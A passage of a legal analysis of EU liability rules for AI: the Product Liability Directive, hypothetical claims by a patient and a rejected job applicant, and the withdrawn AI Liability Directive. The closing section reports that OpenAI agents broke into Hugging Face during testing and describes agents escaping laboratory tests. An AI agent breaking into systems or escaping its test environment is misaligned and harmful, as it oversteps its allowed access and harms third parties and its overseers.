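Her position improves if she can prove that the provider trained the software on too few older patients, in breach of the AI Act's data requirements. If those requirements protect against her kind of injury, the court must presume a defect. The provider would then have to rebut that presumption, perhaps with tests showing that the software ranks older patients as accurately as younger ones. Late treatment is a typical result of a ranking that is too low, so the court would probably presume causation as well. Under the safe harbor,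 she could still lose, because the breach would matter only if the legislature had also made compliance with the AI Act a condition of the provider's protection.

She could not use this argument if the provider had put the software on the market in January 2027. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027, almost a year after the directive begins to apply. Until then, she would need to rely on another safety law, such as the medical devices regulation if it covers the software, or prove the defect without the presumption.

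### Dates and national laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered only those from before that date, so neither applied to a product launched on 9 December. A correction published on 7 May 2026 fixed this.

The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years. However, an older AI system may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified. Recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own continuous learning.

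Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. As of 6 December, Germany is ready but Austria is not. According to the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed the new act on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October. The consultation closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill.

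Januschewsky advises software companies in Austria to prepare as if the new law already applied. The delay could still matter to an injured person, because a directive does not by itself create obligations for private companies. An Austrian patient therefore could not rely on it directly against a provider. The courts would have to apply existing Austrian law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

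Article 19 requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Lawyers will be able to see how much weight courts give to standards, except in cases that settle or end at first instance. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and every five years after that. Its report must cover the costs and benefits of the new rules and the availability of product liability insurance, and compare the EU with other OECD countries, which include the United States.

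## Fault-based claims after the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive leaves several kinds of harm to other laws. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company whose warehouse burns down because of defective AI software cannot. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury, damaged property or lost data. Under recital 24, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves.

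### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses AI software to screen applicants for a job that pays €50,000 a year. The software learned from past hiring decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which mothers have more often than others. It ranks a well-qualified woman near the bottom, and a recruiter glances at the ranking and rejects her. She has lost a salary but suffered no injury or property damage, so she has no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

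The rejected applicant's best claim is probably against the employer, under equality law. EU law prohibits neutral-looking criteria that put women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. If she proves facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. She does not have to show carelessness, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault. Those initial facts are hard for her to find because she knows about only one rejection. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a judge may count the employer's silence against it.

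The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, may help her find out more. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and lets people ask how such decisions are made. If the employer says that a recruiter made the decision, she can argue that the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking, citing *Schufa* (2023), in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. She can also claim compensation under the GDPR, including for distress, if she proves an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them.

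A claim against the software's provider is harder. The general negligence rule in the German Civil Code covers harm to interests such as health, property and personality rights, but not purely financial loss. A second rule imposes liability for breaching a law that protects others, and it can cover lost income. German courts ask whether the legislature meant that law to protect people like the claimant, even as a secondary aim. The applicant could point to the AI Act's requirement that providers examine training data for bias. It seems to fit because it refers to discrimination, but it will not bind providers of recruitment software until 2 December 2027. She would also have to prove that the provider was at fault and that its fault kept her from getting the job.

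### Standards as evidence of care

The provider may reply that it followed a technical standard on training data. Cristina Frattone wrote in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the AI Act's obligations and the related standards give national courts benchmarks for judging fault. Following such a standard would therefore count in the provider's favour.

Complying with a standard would not by itself defeat the claim. In 2009, in a case brought by a driver whose side airbags had gone off when his car hit potholes, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible, and that an industry's usual practice may fall short of this. The case was about industry practice, but the reasoning extends to standards, which can also lag behind research. If researchers had already shown that penalising employment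 gaps disadvantages mothers, a provider that ignored this finding could be negligent even if the standard did not mention the problem.

A provider that ignored a voluntary standard would not automatically be negligent either, though it would have to explain what it did instead. Standards are thus relevant but not conclusive under German law, much like audits under California's enacted SB 813.

### Suing the certifier

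A person injured by a product may also want to sue the outside body that approved it, especially if the manufacturer has no money. Elisabeth Schmitt tried this after receiving breast implants in Germany in 2008. The French manufacturer had used industrial silicone and later became insolvent. Schmitt sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and had never inspected the business records. Schmitt argued that inspecting the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone.

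In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive then in force to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But they must stay alert and take all necessary steps if evidence suggests that a device may not comply. The Court also held that their work is meant to protect patients, but that this did not by itself give patients a right to damages, because the directive did not regulate the liability of notified bodies. National law determines when notified bodies are liable, but it may not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

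Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany. But in 2020, in another implant case, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law. France's highest civil court had also required notified bodies to act on warning signs, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019).

An EU certificate can therefore give an injured person a second defendant, whereas a certificate under California's original bill would have given the developer a defence. In *Schmitt*, the manufacturer had an approved quality system and still used the wrong silicone, so following a standard such as EN 18286 may not prevent defects either. The job applicant would usually have no certifier to sue, because providers of recruitment software assess their own conformity.

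### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* on 28 September 2022 to make claims like the applicant's easier to prove. The directive would have applied to non-contractual, fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, and left the definitions of fault and damage to national law.

Article 3 would have let an applicant ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system, even before suing, if the provider had refused her request for it. The conditions and limits were otherwise much like those in Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive. If a defendant disobeyed an order during the case, the court would have had to presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted that presumption.

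Article 4 dealt with causation. An applicant may be able to prove that a provider used poor training data, but not that the data produced her particular ranking. The court would have presumed that link if three conditions were met:

- The claimant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it after a failure to disclose. The fault had to breach a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
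- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output.
- The claimant proved that the output led to her damage.

The applicant would still have had to prove that the ranking was the reason she did not get the job. If the employer had ten better candidates, her claim for lost salary would have failed. The provider could have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the software ranked her just as low after retraining on better data. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that she could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

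Under the proposed directive, compliance with the AI Act would have mattered most in claims against providers of high-risk systems. In those claims, only a breach of a listed requirement could have triggered the presumption of causation. The requirements covered data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and prompt corrective action. The court would also have had to take the provider's risk management into account.

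This was the closest the proposal came to a safe harbor, but it was not one, because a claimant who could not use the presumption could still have tried to prove causation in the ordinary way, and member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants. The proposal also did not create strict liability, an option the European Commission planned to review after five years. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof because it feared that doing so would hamper innovation.

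The proposal might not have helped this applicant. VLAIO's *New liability rules on products and AI*, which reproduces the Commission's 2022 announcement, gives discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a claim that would become easier. But recital 15 of the proposal excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only provided information or advice. The provider would have argued that the recruiter made the decision. Frattone's Verfassungsblog article criticised this exclusion because people often follow such advice without checking it, but suggested that courts could narrow it by applying the reasoning in *Schufa*.

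### The withdrawal and the reasons for it

Work on the proposed directive paused while the EU negotiated the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. On 11 February 2025, the Commission published a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It confirmed the decision in July, after some member states and members of the European Parliament objected. The formal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI liability directive*. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

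National rules on fault continued to apply after the withdrawal because the proposal had never become law. Developers therefore gained no immunity, and claimants did not get the help with proof that the proposal would have given them.

The Commission attributed the withdrawal mainly to deadlock. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to take the proposal forward. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which already cover some aspects of liability. Parliament's Internal Market Committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Product Liability Directive now gives people with physical injuries rights to disclosure and presumptions similar to those in the proposal, but this overlap does not extend to the job applicant or to companies.

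In *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, Kroet described the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. Others suspected American pressure. The work programme came out around the time of the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation and met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist MEP, sued the Commission for documents about the withdrawal, saying the Commission had delayed his requests. The timing is weak evidence of pressure, because the proposal was already in trouble before the summit.

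Axel Voss, the German centre-right MEP in charge of the directive, wanted to keep negotiating. In *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Stieffatre quoted him as saying that the EU had "27 different liability laws" and could perhaps combine them, though he was prepared to drop the proposal if it added no value. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. The directive did leave the definition of fault to each country, but withdrawing it did nothing to reduce the differences between them. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP who had helped negotiate the AI Act, later asked the Commission to revive the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*.

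### What might replace it

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the law professor Philipp Hacker had already criticised the 2022 package as "half-hearted" and proposed replacing both directives with a single regulation that would apply uniformly across the EU. Makers of high-risk systems that should not cause harm at all, such as self-driving cars and medical AI, would face strict liability. Systems that rank and reject people inevitably disadvantage some of them, so their makers would face only rebuttable presumptions of defectiveness and causation. The job applicant's claim would probably fall into the second group.

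Hacker combined this wider liability with safe harbors, defined in numbers as far as possible, to encourage innovation and give companies legal certainty. This is better for victims than immunity alone, because they would gain new rights in return. Numerical safe harbors would also be less vague than those based on good procedures, but the numbers are hard to choose. For example, hiring software could meet a limit on the difference between rejection rates for men and women and still reject the best-qualified women.

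A European Parliament study published in July 2025 recommends a strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy. The study found that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive adequately addressed the risks of these systems.

The dispute returned to Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger would not. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

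Van Sparrentak's comparison overlooks the Product Liability Directive, which will treat a defective AI product much like a defective charger. But Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes an interview in which Benifei said that fines can punish a breach of the AI Act without paying its victims. The Commission made a similar argument in 2022, when it justified the liability proposal partly by saying that safety rules do not compensate injured people.

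### Harm from AI agents under test

Van Sparrentak also wanted liability rules to cover the testing and development of AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm.

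The Product Liability Directive largely supports him. A hacked company cannot claim because it is not a natural person. An individual who lost family photographs in the same attack could in principle claim for the lost data, but the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market means first supplying a product for distribution or use in the EU, and putting into service means its first use there, in both cases in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that proves it did neither is not liable.

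The individual could argue that a company testing a future commercial model is already using it commercially. That argument stretches the text, and it is weaker if the developer runs the test outside the EU. Claiming would be easier if the agents ran on a model the developer already sold in Europe.

The AI Act has a similar limit. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exception for real-world tests is written for planned trials and does not easily fit an agent that escapes from a laboratory test. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, but victims would not be compensated even if the investigation succeeded.

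The AI Act lets companies test AI systems in a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by a national authority. Under Article 57, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others.

Victims of an escaped agent can still sue under national fault law, which does not require the product to be on the market. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies, so a German company could rely on German law against a Californian developer. The company would have to prove that the developer was careless, for instance by giving agents internet access without adequate controls, but the developer would hold most of the evidence.

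Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would only partly solve this problem. It covered companies, but its right to disclosure applied only to high-risk systems, and an experimental agent may not be one. For other systems, the court could presume causation only if the claimant had first proved fault and would find causation excessively difficult to prove. To help victims of failed tests, legislators would need to extend the right to disclosure to models that are not yet on the market.
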